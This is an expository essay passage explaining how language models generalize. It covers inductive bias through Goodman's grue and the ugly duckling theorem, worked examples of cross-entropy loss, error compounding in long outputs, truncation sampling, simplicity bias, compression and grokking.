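Calude and Longo add that too much information tends to behave like very little, but this is true only in some cases. If a learner is checking one particular pattern, more data helps. A coin may well land heads on tosses 1, 5 and 9, but it is very unlikely to land heads on every fourth toss for 900 tosses. The problem arises when there are also very many patterns to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs. If chance made one unrelated pair in a thousand look connected, there could be up to 2.5 million false connections among pairs alone. There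 are 125 trillion ordered triples, so most of them cannot occur even once in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens.

### Which regularities will continue?

Even if a learner could remove every accidental pattern and keep only regularities that hold without exception in its data, it would still have to decide which of them to extend to new cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". Under the definition in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), an object is grue if it is green and observed before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and not observed before then.

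Every emerald examined so far is green. Each one is also grue, because it is green and was examined before 2036. The evidence is therefore equally good for "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first statement implies that an emerald dug up in 2037 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words we start with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before 2036, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2036, and otherwise bleen". Goodman thought we trust "green" because people have long used it successfully in predictions, which is a fact about us and our language as well as about emeralds.

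There are grue-like rules for grammar too. Consider the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, unless the subject contains both "Walden" and "cabinet", in which case the verb agrees with the nearest noun. If no subject in the corpus contains both words, this rule fits the corpus as well as the ordinary one does, unlike "agree with the most recent noun", which about 5% of the sentences in Wikipedia contradict. One can make up a similar rule for any combination of words that the corpus lacks. A larger corpus would refute some of these rules but leave countless others.

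The same problem arises when people test AI systems, because a good score does not show which description of a system's abilities is right. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that two such descriptions may fit every question in a test equally well and still give different predictions about a new request.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by counting that such rivals are not rare. In their example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner knows that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, assuming that the rule leaves every number unchanged.

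But the learner has seen only three of the 19 numbers, and each of the other 16 could have any of 19 results. This leaves 19¹⁶ rules that fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. They divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, about 15 quintillion to each. So if every rule counts equally, the three examples provide no reason to prefer the answer 0 to 7 or 12.

The rivals needn't be random lists of numbers, either. One of them is

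f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the numbers wrap round to 0 after 18, as on a clock with 19 hours. The product is zero when x is 4, 8 or 11, so this formula gives the right result in all three known cases. For 0, it gives 9. The calculation works in the same way for any number of examples, as long as at least one case remains unseen.

The world's rules may not be a random selection from all possible rules, and simple rules have generally worked well. This is a sensible reason to prefer simple rules in practice, but it assumes that a pattern in past cases will continue, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to that assumption. If each past problem is treated as one more data point, "simple rules always work" and "simple rules have worked until now" fit the record equally well. A learner has to start with some preference among the rules that fit its data, called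 its inductive bias, and this is how it avoids Goodman's problem in practice.

### No neutral measure of similarity

A learner that treats new cases like the most similar old ones, instead of choosing between rules, still has to choose what counts as similar. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things are exactly as similar as any other two. This is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

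An example with three birds, a duckling and swans A and B, shows how the proof works. A property divides the birds into those that have it and those that don't, so each possible group of birds corresponds to a property. There are eight such groups, including the empty one. The two swans are together in two of them, the group of just the swans and the group of all three birds. The duckling and swan A are also together in two, the group of just those two and the group of all three. By this count, swan A has as much in common with the duckling as with swan B.

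We would naturally say that being a swan matters more than being either the duckling or swan A. The theorem shows that judging similarity depends on giving some properties more weight than others, and that a complete list of properties doesn't determine the weights. It doesn't show that we are wrong to favour being a swan, or that all ways of judging similarity are equally useful.

The longest-match method of Liu and colleagues has weights of this kind built in. It compares contexts only by whether they end in the same tokens. If "The keys to the cabinet" were missing from the corpus, the method might fall back on "to the cabinet", which would also match sentences about a single key. A sentence beginning "The keys to the old cupboard" would be a better guide to the verb, but the method would not use it because "cupboard" and "cabinet" are different words. To use that sentence, a model would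 have to treat the two words as alike, and give more weight to whether the subject is singular or plural than to the exact words just before the verb.

Almost every context a language model is given is new, so it constantly has to rely on this kind of judgement. The same corpus supports both good and bad judgements. Shannon's chain of word pairs and a current assistant both use the statistics of English, so their use of statistics cannot explain why only the assistant's text is coherent.

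## How does training make wrong continuations unlikely?

Much of the selection happens in pretraining, which reduces a single number measuring how poorly the model predicted the token the writer used. This number doesn't directly measure grammar, sense or truth, but reducing it makes most wrong continuations unlikely, including many that nobody has ever identified as wrong.

### The loss on one verb

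The number is the cross-entropy loss. For one prediction, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

loss = −ln p(next token)

If the model gave that token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. As the probability approaches 0, the loss grows without limit.

Suppose a training text contains "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". After "cabinet", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.5, "are" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.2. The next token is "are", so the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If the model had given "are" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

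To reduce the loss, the training program starts from the network's scores for the tokens, which a formula called softmax turns into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum covers every token on the list. The gradient for a score is the rate at which the loss rises as that score rises. With softmax, the gradient is p − 1 for the token that came next and simply p for every other token. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient:

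| Token | Probability | Gradient | Score moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.3 | −0.7 | up |
| is | 0.5 | 0.5 | down |
| all others | 0.2 in total | 0.2 in total | down, each very slightly |

The score for "is" falls because the writer used a different token, not because anyone labelled "is" as wrong. It falls further than any other score because "is" had the highest probability. If the program moved the scores by a tenth of these gradients, "are" would rise from 0.30 to about 0.32 and "is" would fall from 0.50 to about 0.48. In practice, the program changes the weights that produce the scores.

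"Were" would also have fit, but this sentence lowers its score too. The loss on one sentence doesn't separate wrong tokens from good ones that the writer happened not to use. The difference appears only over many sentences, because writers often use "were" after a plural subject and hardly ever use "is".

### Many sentences together

Suppose in contexts like this one, writers use "are" 60% of the time, "were" 40% of the time and "is" never. The gradient for "are" is p − 1 in 60% of cases and p in the rest, which averages p − 0.6. The upward and downward changes therefore cancel when the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6. For "were" they cancel at 0.4, and for "is" only at 0.

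The average loss is lowest at these same probabilities. A model that gives "are" 0.6 and "were" 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. An even split gives 0.69, and 0.9 for "are" with 0.1 for "were" gives 0.98, so a model does badly if it puts too much on the most common word. The general formula, with q for the true probabilities and p for the model's, is

average loss = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

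The first sum on the right, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the writers' choices, which no model can reduce. The second is never negative and is zero only when p and q are the same, so the entropy is the minimum loss. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) notes that the loss approaches this minimum along a fairly predictable curve as developers add weights, text and computation.

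Even a very small model shows the change during training. Williamson gives samples from a transformer trained on Shakespeare, each continuing the prompt "To be or not". After 200 training steps, the output was close to random letters. After 1,000 steps, it began "To be or nothing are good men", and after 2,400 steps, it began "To be or not to be some of you shall know".

Most contexts longer than a few words occur only once, so the model can't learn the 60% and 40% probabilities from repeated examples of "The keys to the cabinet". It has to combine what it learns from different sentences, which it can do because it uses the same weights for all of them.

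### Choices that writers had already made

The true probability of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" is close to zero because someone who writes these words is usually thinking of the keys, and so writes "are". If they write "is" by mistake, they or an editor may correct it. Writers also tend to stay on their subject. "Bank" is connected with both rivers and loans, but someone describing a walk along a river bank won't normally go on to discuss interest rates.

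Writers rejected most of the wrong connections before the text existed, so the corpus contains the connections they kept but no list of those they rejected. The model still learns from these choices through the loss. When it gives probability to a continuation that writers avoid, training lowers that probability, and few texts contain the continuation and would raise it again.

The objection is partly right. The training text was coherent because people had something to say, so a critic can fairly call the model's coherence borrowed. But learning from people's writing isn't enough to produce coherent text. Shannon's chain of word pairs also came from printed books, and it stopped making sense within a few words because it picked each word using only the one before it, ignoring everything else the writer's choice had depended on.

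Writers also select for things other than truth. According to Williamson, a model fresh from pretraining is likely to insult, lie or write gibberish about as often as the writers did on the part of the internet it was trained on.

### When surface cues are no longer enough

A model can reduce its loss a lot with simple cues, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun, which is right about 95% of the time. A model using only this cue would do best by giving a probability of 0.95 to the verb form, singular or plural, that agrees with the nearest noun and 0.05 to the other. Its average loss on that choice would be about 0.20.

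Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the form that matches the nearest noun. When that form is correct, the gradient for its score is 0.95 − 1, so training raises the score in proportion to 0.05. When the form is wrong, training lowers its score in proportion to 0.95, which is 19 times as much. But the form is correct 19 times as often as it is wrong, so the changes cancel. A model that could use only the nearest noun would learn nothing more from these sentences.

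A transformer can also use the subject, and the verb agrees with the subject in both kinds of sentence. Changes to any weights that connect the two therefore mostly reinforce each other, and the connection gets stronger until the loss on this choice is close to zero. This would explain why the models Michaelov and Arnett tested began by matching the verb to the nearest noun and only later got all the sentence types right.

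Predicting some tokens requires much more than finding the subject. Williamson's example is a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook with one symbol hidden. Any mathematician can see that the missing symbol names a point, but the rest of the paragraph doesn't settle which one. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain. If five letters were equally plausible, guessing among them would give a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61, while following the proof would bring the loss close to zero. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting the next token "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

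That argument is strong for tokens like this one when the model has not seen the proof before. The model's computation must depend on what the proof has established about the points, or the model would keep choosing the wrong letter. The argument is weaker for a proof in a well-known textbook, which the model could have memorised.

The argument also doesn't apply to every model with a low average loss, because an average can hide failures on the tokens that matter most. If one token in a thousand requires following a proof, guessing at every such token adds only about 0.0016 to the average. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Models with lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) on those tokens did better on tasks, with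 a correlation of −0.96, but perplexity on the other 91% had almost no relation to task performance. A model could therefore improve its average a good deal by getting better at tokens that require little understanding.

### What the loss leaves behind

Even a model with very low loss can leave some probability on junk, meaning tokens that make no sense in the context. Suppose a model is otherwise perfect but assigns 1% of its probability to junk at every step. This multiplies the probability of each sensible token by 0.99, which adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss per token. For comparison, GPT-2's average loss on human text was about 2.5 in the experiments in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019).

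The 1% matters much more when the model generates text, because the chance of at least one error grows with each token. Over 500 independent draws, the chance of avoiding junk is only about 0.7%. A fault that hardly affects the loss could therefore put at least one senseless token on almost every page of that length.

Training is also slow to lower the probability of wrong tokens that are already very unlikely. If 10,000 tokens share the 1% equally, each has a probability of one in a million, and the gradient for its score is the same size. Training therefore quickly lowers the score of a likely wrong word such as "is", but hardly changes the scores of these tokens. Holtzman and colleagues called this part of the distribution the "unreliable tail". It consists of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together have too much probability.

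*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the loss even favors keeping a tail of small probabilities on unlikely tokens. When a token turns up that had a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8, but it would be infinite if the probability had been zero. Unless a model can exclude exactly the impossible tokens, it gets a lower loss by giving every token a little probability. The paper therefore treats a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and one that is nearly uniform over all tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that softmax couldn't produce a zero anyway, because exp(z) is positive for every score z.

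One junk token can also affect the tokens after it. Hewitt and colleagues showed this with a 5-gram model mixed with a uniform distribution. It wrote fairly normal medical prose until it drew a word that had never followed the previous four in its corpus. The new context was also missing from the corpus, so the model could draw only from the uniform distribution and continued with words such as "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth focused". A neural network can still compute useful probabilities in an unfamiliar context, but it may still fail to recover from a bad token.

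### Do small errors ruin long texts?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that they do, and that the fault lies in generating text one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

In slides quoted by the news site PPC Land, LeCun states his assumption that errors are independent and calls the way they compound "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) estimates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate per token is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. Under this assumption, better training would make longer correct answers possible, but with any fixed error rate, the chance of a correct answer would still approach zero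 as the answer got longer.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them.

The error rate is certainly not the same for every token. After "The keys to the", almost any noun will do, while the verb has to agree with a word further back. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a formula with two rates, one for a small number of key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

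P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose 45 of the 500 tokens on a page are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 455 have an error rate of 0.01%. The chance of a correct page is then about 61%, compared with 0.7% if every token had a 1% error rate.

This helps a lot on one page, but if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, the chance falls to 0.7% at ten pages. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, since even a book depends on a limited number of important decisions. They have not measured this, and they admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single test.

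Errors aren't independent either, which can make an error-free answer more or less likely. If errors tend to occur together, more answers will contain none. But an error also stays in the context, where it can cause others. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each error raises the failure rate of later steps, so that the rate grows exponentially. Its equations are illustrative and haven't been fitted to data.

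A defender of LeCun makes a similar point in a discussion reproduced in the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*. A model learns from text written by people, but as it generates, its own output makes up more and more of its context. In a chess commentary, it might write that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, so the model has had little practice continuing from it and may go on as if the queen were gone. The defender later played chess with GPT-4, which made legal moves for much longer than its predecessor but eventually lost track of the board.

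The assumption that models can't recover from errors is the weakest of the three. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) is right that a model cannot roll back an early error, but the model can still write "that's wrong, the queen is still on d8" and continue from there. The blogger Gwern replied to LeCun's defender that models reasoning in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of a correct final answer can therefore rise as the text gets longer, which is impossible under LeCun's formula.

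Recovery makes a large difference even when it is slow. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, and once off track has a 10% chance per token of getting back. The share of time it is on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and doesn't keep falling as the text gets longer. The chance of 500 tokens without a slip is still 0.7%, but most texts don't need to be free of slips. Under LeCun's formula, an answer counts as wrong even if it corrects its mistake in the next sentence.

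LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The formula does not describe how current models work, since they now do research mathematics, in which a single uncorrected error can ruin a long argument. It is still a good reason to keep the error rate low and to let models check what they have written.

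### Cutting off the tail

The software that draws the tokens can reduce the probability of junk without any further training. One way is to change the temperature T, which divides every score before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a lower one favours the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, also favours likely tokens. It keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.95, and scales up those probabilities so that they sum to 1.

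Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" 60%, "were" 30%, "is" 9% and 10,000 junk tokens the remaining 1% between them, in equal shares:

| Method | are | were | is | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 79% | 20% | 2% | 0.000002% |
| Temperature 1.3 | 46% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Temperature 1 with top-p of 0.95 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 0% |

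Both a low temperature and top-p get rid of nonsensical continuations, but top-p keeps "is" because "are" and "were" together reach only 90%. Top-p removes continuations that training had already made very unlikely, so a wrong word can remain if it is fairly likely.

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p in a 2019 paper that tried to explain why GPT-2 wrote so badly with the obvious methods. They gave it the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When they sampled from the full probability distribution, the story turned to Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge." When they searched for the most probable continuation, GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

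Always taking the most probable token was no better, and 74% of the resulting passages got stuck in a loop. Each time a phrase appeared, it became more likely to appear again. Human text is much less predictable. Its perplexity under GPT-2's probabilities was 12.4, compared with 1.5 for text made from the most probable tokens, 13.1 for top-p sampling, and 22.7 for sampling from the full distribution. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most probable text is seldom what anyone would write.

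Any cut-off involves a compromise. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, so it can exclude good words when many would fit and admit bad ones when only a few would. Top-p adapts to the distribution but can still cut too much. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so a top-p of 0.95 excluded every other continuation. They proposed a cut-off that depends on how uncertain the model is. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

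About a dozen of these methods are now in use, and the choice between them seems to matter little for getting answers right. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that nearly all of them keep the tokens at the top of the list and differ only in where they cut it. In their tests on mathematics and science questions, two methods would nearly always write different text, but accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points in the eight pairs tested for it.

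Some companies have stopped letting users adjust these settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommended leaving the temperature at 1, because lower values could cause looping or worse reasoning. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page now states that the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states the same about Claude 5 Sonnet. The companies may still use these sampling methods themselves.

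If current models were coherent because the tail is cut, removing the cut should make them much worse. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested this on open models with up to 12 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems and harder multiple-choice questions. Six of the 13 models lost between 17 and 38 points on the multiple-choice questions when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. These models rambled until they reached the length limit or never gave an answer, rather than giving more wrong answers.

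At a temperature of 1.3, cutting the tail recovered most of the loss. But in the models that still performed well at higher temperatures, no method clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1, the range most systems use. La Rosa used only 50 questions per task, so small gains remain possible.

For tasks like these, the distributions of such models contain so little junk that they don't need a cut-off at ordinary temperatures. GPT-2 needed one to write a coherent news story at a temperature of 1. Pretraining is only part of the reason for the difference. Two of La Rosa's models, Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B, have the same pretraining and differ only in post-training, but Llama lost 38 points on the multiple-choice questions and Hermes lost 19.

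## Why do learned patterns carry over to sentences never seen?

Almost every sentence a model continues is new, but the training loss measures only how well it predicts the training text. Many rules would fit that text equally well but give different predictions for new sentences, which is Goodman's riddle again. The rule a model learns depends on which words and contexts it treats as similar, and on which patterns it learns most easily.

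### Words that keep similar company

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris argued that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Another linguist, J. R. Firth, made a similar point in 1957 when he wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." For example, "oculist" can replace "eye-doctor" in most sentences, but it can replace "lawyer" in far fewer.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied this idea to a neural language model in 2003. Their network learned a vector for each word while learning to predict the next word. They illustrated the benefit with the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom". If the vectors are similar for "cat" and "dog", "walking" and "running", "bedroom" and "room", "the" and "a", and "is" and "was", then training on this sentence also makes "A dog was running in a room" more probable. Six of the words have two options each, so one sentence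 provides evidence about 63 others.

The vectors become similar because this lowers the loss. "Cat" and "dog" both often come before "slept" and "ate", so training changes both vectors in ways that make those words more probable. Some of what carries over is wrong. A network trained mostly on text about cats may predict that a dog will purr, and only text about dogs will correct this. "Hot" and "cold" also appear in very similar contexts, although they are opposites.

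The network's perplexity was about 24% lower than that of the best n-gram model on about a million words of varied American English, and about 8% lower on a larger collection of news stories.

Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem showed that a list of properties can't determine which similarities matter. For a language model, prediction largely determines this, since training makes the model treat two words alike to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

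### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky argued that statistics can't tell "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, but his argument did not allow for this kind of similarity. In a passage that Futrell and Mahowald quote, he applied the argument to "any statistical model for grammaticalness", not only to models that count.

The computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested this in 2000 with a model that looked only at the last word, like a bigram model, but went from one word to the next by way of a class of words:

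P(next word | last word) = Σ_c P(class c | last word) × P(next word | class c)

The model had 16 classes. Training adjusted them to make a collection of newspaper text as probable as possible, without any information about which words were nouns or verbs.

Suppose a word from a noun-like class follows "green" 70% of the time, and "ideas" accounts for one in a thousand uses of that class. The probability of "ideas" after "green" is then 0.0007, even if the pair has never occurred. Suppose also that a word from an adjective-like class follows "ideas" only 2% of the time, and "green" accounts for one in a thousand uses of that class. The probability of "green" after "ideas" is then 0.00002, which is 35 times lower.

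These numbers are only an illustration, but Pereira's model gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reverse. The sentence has four pairs of neighbouring words, so an average advantage of about 21 to 1 per pair would produce this ratio.

Chomsky was therefore right about models that only count strings but wrong about statistical models in general. Pereira's model still captured very little grammar. It predicted each word from only the previous one, so it could not have identified "keys" as the subject in "The keys to the cabinet".

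### A short rule or a long list

Similar vectors explain how evidence from one sentence spreads to others, but not which rule that evidence supports. One way to compare rules is to measure how much each one shortens a description of the text.

Cross-entropy loss measures code length. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can record that token in about −log₂ p bits, which is the loss divided by ln 2. In the earlier example, "are" takes 1.74 bits when the model gives it a probability of 0.3 and 0.15 bits when the probability is 0.9.

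Arithmetic coding comes very close to these lengths. It starts with the line from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It then keeps the stretch that belongs to the actual token, divides that stretch among the possible second tokens, and so on. The better the predictions, the longer the final stretch, and the fewer digits are needed to specify a point inside it. Someone with the same model can recover the whole text from that point.

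Now suppose you want to send a friend a list of verb forms, each either singular or plural, and the friend already has the rest of every sentence. You can use one bit for each verb, or send a rule followed by a list of its exceptions. The lengths of the rules below are invented, but the nearest-noun rule fails 5% of the time, roughly as it does in Wikipedia:

| Method | Bits for the rule | Total for 100 verbs | Total for 1,000 | Total for 10,000 |
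|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agree with the nearest noun, plus exceptions | 50 | 79 | 336 | 2,914 |
| Agree with the subject | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Agree with the subject, unless it contains both "Walden" and "cabinet" | 230 | 230 | 230 | 230 |

With 100 verbs, the nearest-noun rule gives the shortest message. Beyond about 520 verbs, listing its exceptions takes more bits than stating the rule about subjects. The small transformers that Michaelov and Arnett tested also learned the nearest-noun rule before the rule about subjects. The rule about "Walden", which is the kind Goodman worried about, fits every sentence in the list, but its extra condition takes 30 bits to state and doesn't shorten the rest of the message.

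Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models to compress data in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. It also reduced pieces of photographs to less than half their size and recorded speech to about a fifth, compressing them more than PNG and FLAC did, though those formats are made for images and sound.

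Chinchilla was trained mostly on text, so it must have picked up the patterns in each image or recording from the part it had already processed. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do this, and their compressed images were larger than the originals.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which the friend would also need. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so using it to send one gigabyte makes no sense. It is fairer to compare a model with its own training text. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, also at two bytes per weight, while its 15 trillion training tokens, at four characters each, make about 60,000 gigabytes of text. The weights are a little over 1% of that size, so the model can't have stored all its training text word for word.

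### Why short rules are safer

A short rule that fits many cases is unlikely to do so by luck, because there are few short rules. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, give a standard bound that makes this precise. If a rule takes K bits to state in a language fixed in advance, and the learner has n training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

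With 100,000 training cases and a δ of 1%, a rule of 1,000 bits will have an error rate on new cases at most 6 percentage points above its rate in training. For a rule of 100,000 bits, the margin is 59 points, which is too large to be useful for a yes-or-no question. The bound assumes that all cases, old and new, are drawn independently from the same source.

Whether such a bound applies to a language model depends on how far one can compress the model itself. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds of this kind tight enough to be informative, for models with over 800 million parameters. The bounds improved as the models grew, which counts against the idea that larger models are only better at reproducing their training text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), which extended the bounds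 to models with up to 70 billion parameters, points out that the earlier models had to be compressed so heavily that they generated poor text.

### A bias that comes with the network

The training loss has no penalty for the length of a model's rules. A network with billions of weights could store long lists of exceptions without increasing its loss, so something else must make shorter rules more likely.

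Learned patterns carry over partly because neural networks tend towards simple functions even before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all of which are as irregular as a list of coin tosses. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

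They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the rest. The networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple.

Earlier studies had found a similar bias but couldn't rule out that some other property of the networks was responsible. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by starting the networks from larger random weights. The networks still fit the training half perfectly but made many more mistakes on the other half.

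Even the weakened networks favoured the simplest functions over the average function by a factor of about 10²⁵. This bias wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless each extra bit also roughly halves a function's probability, the complex functions are together more likely than the simple ones because there are so many more of them.

None of the networks did well when the target function was complex, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right. For any problem where a learner gets an unseen case right, there is another that differs only in the answer to that case, which the learner gets wrong.

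Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it has little relevance to real problems. Nearly all possible problems are random, like Calude and Longo's databases, while real data compresses well. As evidence that one bias can suit very different subjects, they took networks designed for photographs and trained them on tables of data, such as airline delays, arranged as small images. The networks still generalized well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

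They also tested language models on number sequences made by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. Even a GPT-2 with random weights, before any training, gave higher probability to repetitive strings.

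But a preference for repetition can produce bad prose, as it did when GPT-2 got stuck in loops. "Simplicity" may also cover several different tendencies. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) calls the simplicity bias a "broad and vague characterization" of what makes transformers so widely useful.

### From memorized sums to a rule

Training can also replace a memorized list with a rule. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described small networks that quickly learned their training examples, kept failing on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly got those right too. They called this "grokking".

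In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap round to 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 is 7. Its training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Within a couple of thousand passes through these pairs, it got their sums right but most of the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After roughly 10,000 passes, it got nearly all the others right too. By then it was representing the numbers as positions on circles and adding them by rotation, much like adding hours on a clock.

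The network had already learned its training sums, so its predictions had little room to improve. Weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, drove the change. A rule that covers all the sums can work with smaller weights than a separate memory for each one, so weight decay gradually moved the network towards the rule. Without weight decay or something similar, the network went on memorizing.

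Language models rarely have the chance to learn like this, because most text in a large corpus appears once or a few times in pretraining, not thousands of times. This makes coincidences less of a problem, since learning one from a single document doesn't help the model unless it sees that document again. In a single pass, each text is new to the model when it makes its predictions, so the loss measures how well what it learned from earlier texts carries over.

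Suppose every relevant sentence changes the strength of a connection by one unit. If the connection holds throughout the language, the changes all go the same way, and after a million sentences they add up to a million. If it is a coincidence, later sentences are as likely to weaken it as to strengthen it, and the total is typically around a thousand, the square root of a million. In real training the changes vary in size and get smaller as the loss falls, but consistent changes still add up while the others largely cancel out.

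Training strengthens a connection according to how often it recurs, and whether the connection is true has no direct effect. A fact that appears in only one document gets about as little reinforcement as a coincidental word pattern in that document. A misleading cue that recurs throughout the corpus gets a lot of reinforcement, as does a passage that thousands of websites have copied.

### Languages that nobody could speak

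If models favour some patterns over others, they should learn some languages more easily than others. Chomsky, like Bolhuis and colleagues, claims instead that they learn "impossible" languages, which no human community could speak, as easily as real ones. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that bringing up children with only an impossible language would be "deeply unethical", so it would be hard to test how people learn one. Researchers can train GPT-2 on such a language without this ethical problem.

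Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, altered a collection of English text in about a dozen ways and trained a new GPT-2 on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in an order that depended only on the sentence's length. Others reversed the sentence, or put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb, which requires counting.

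In every case, the model trained on the text closest to normal English learned best. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. Shuffling within groups of three words hindered learning less than shuffling within groups of ten. Reversal and counting made only a small difference. The models learned to place the verb marker by counting, though less reliably than they learned to place it right after the verb.

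Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, meaning it learns more easily when words that help predict each other are close together. Human languages tend to have this property.

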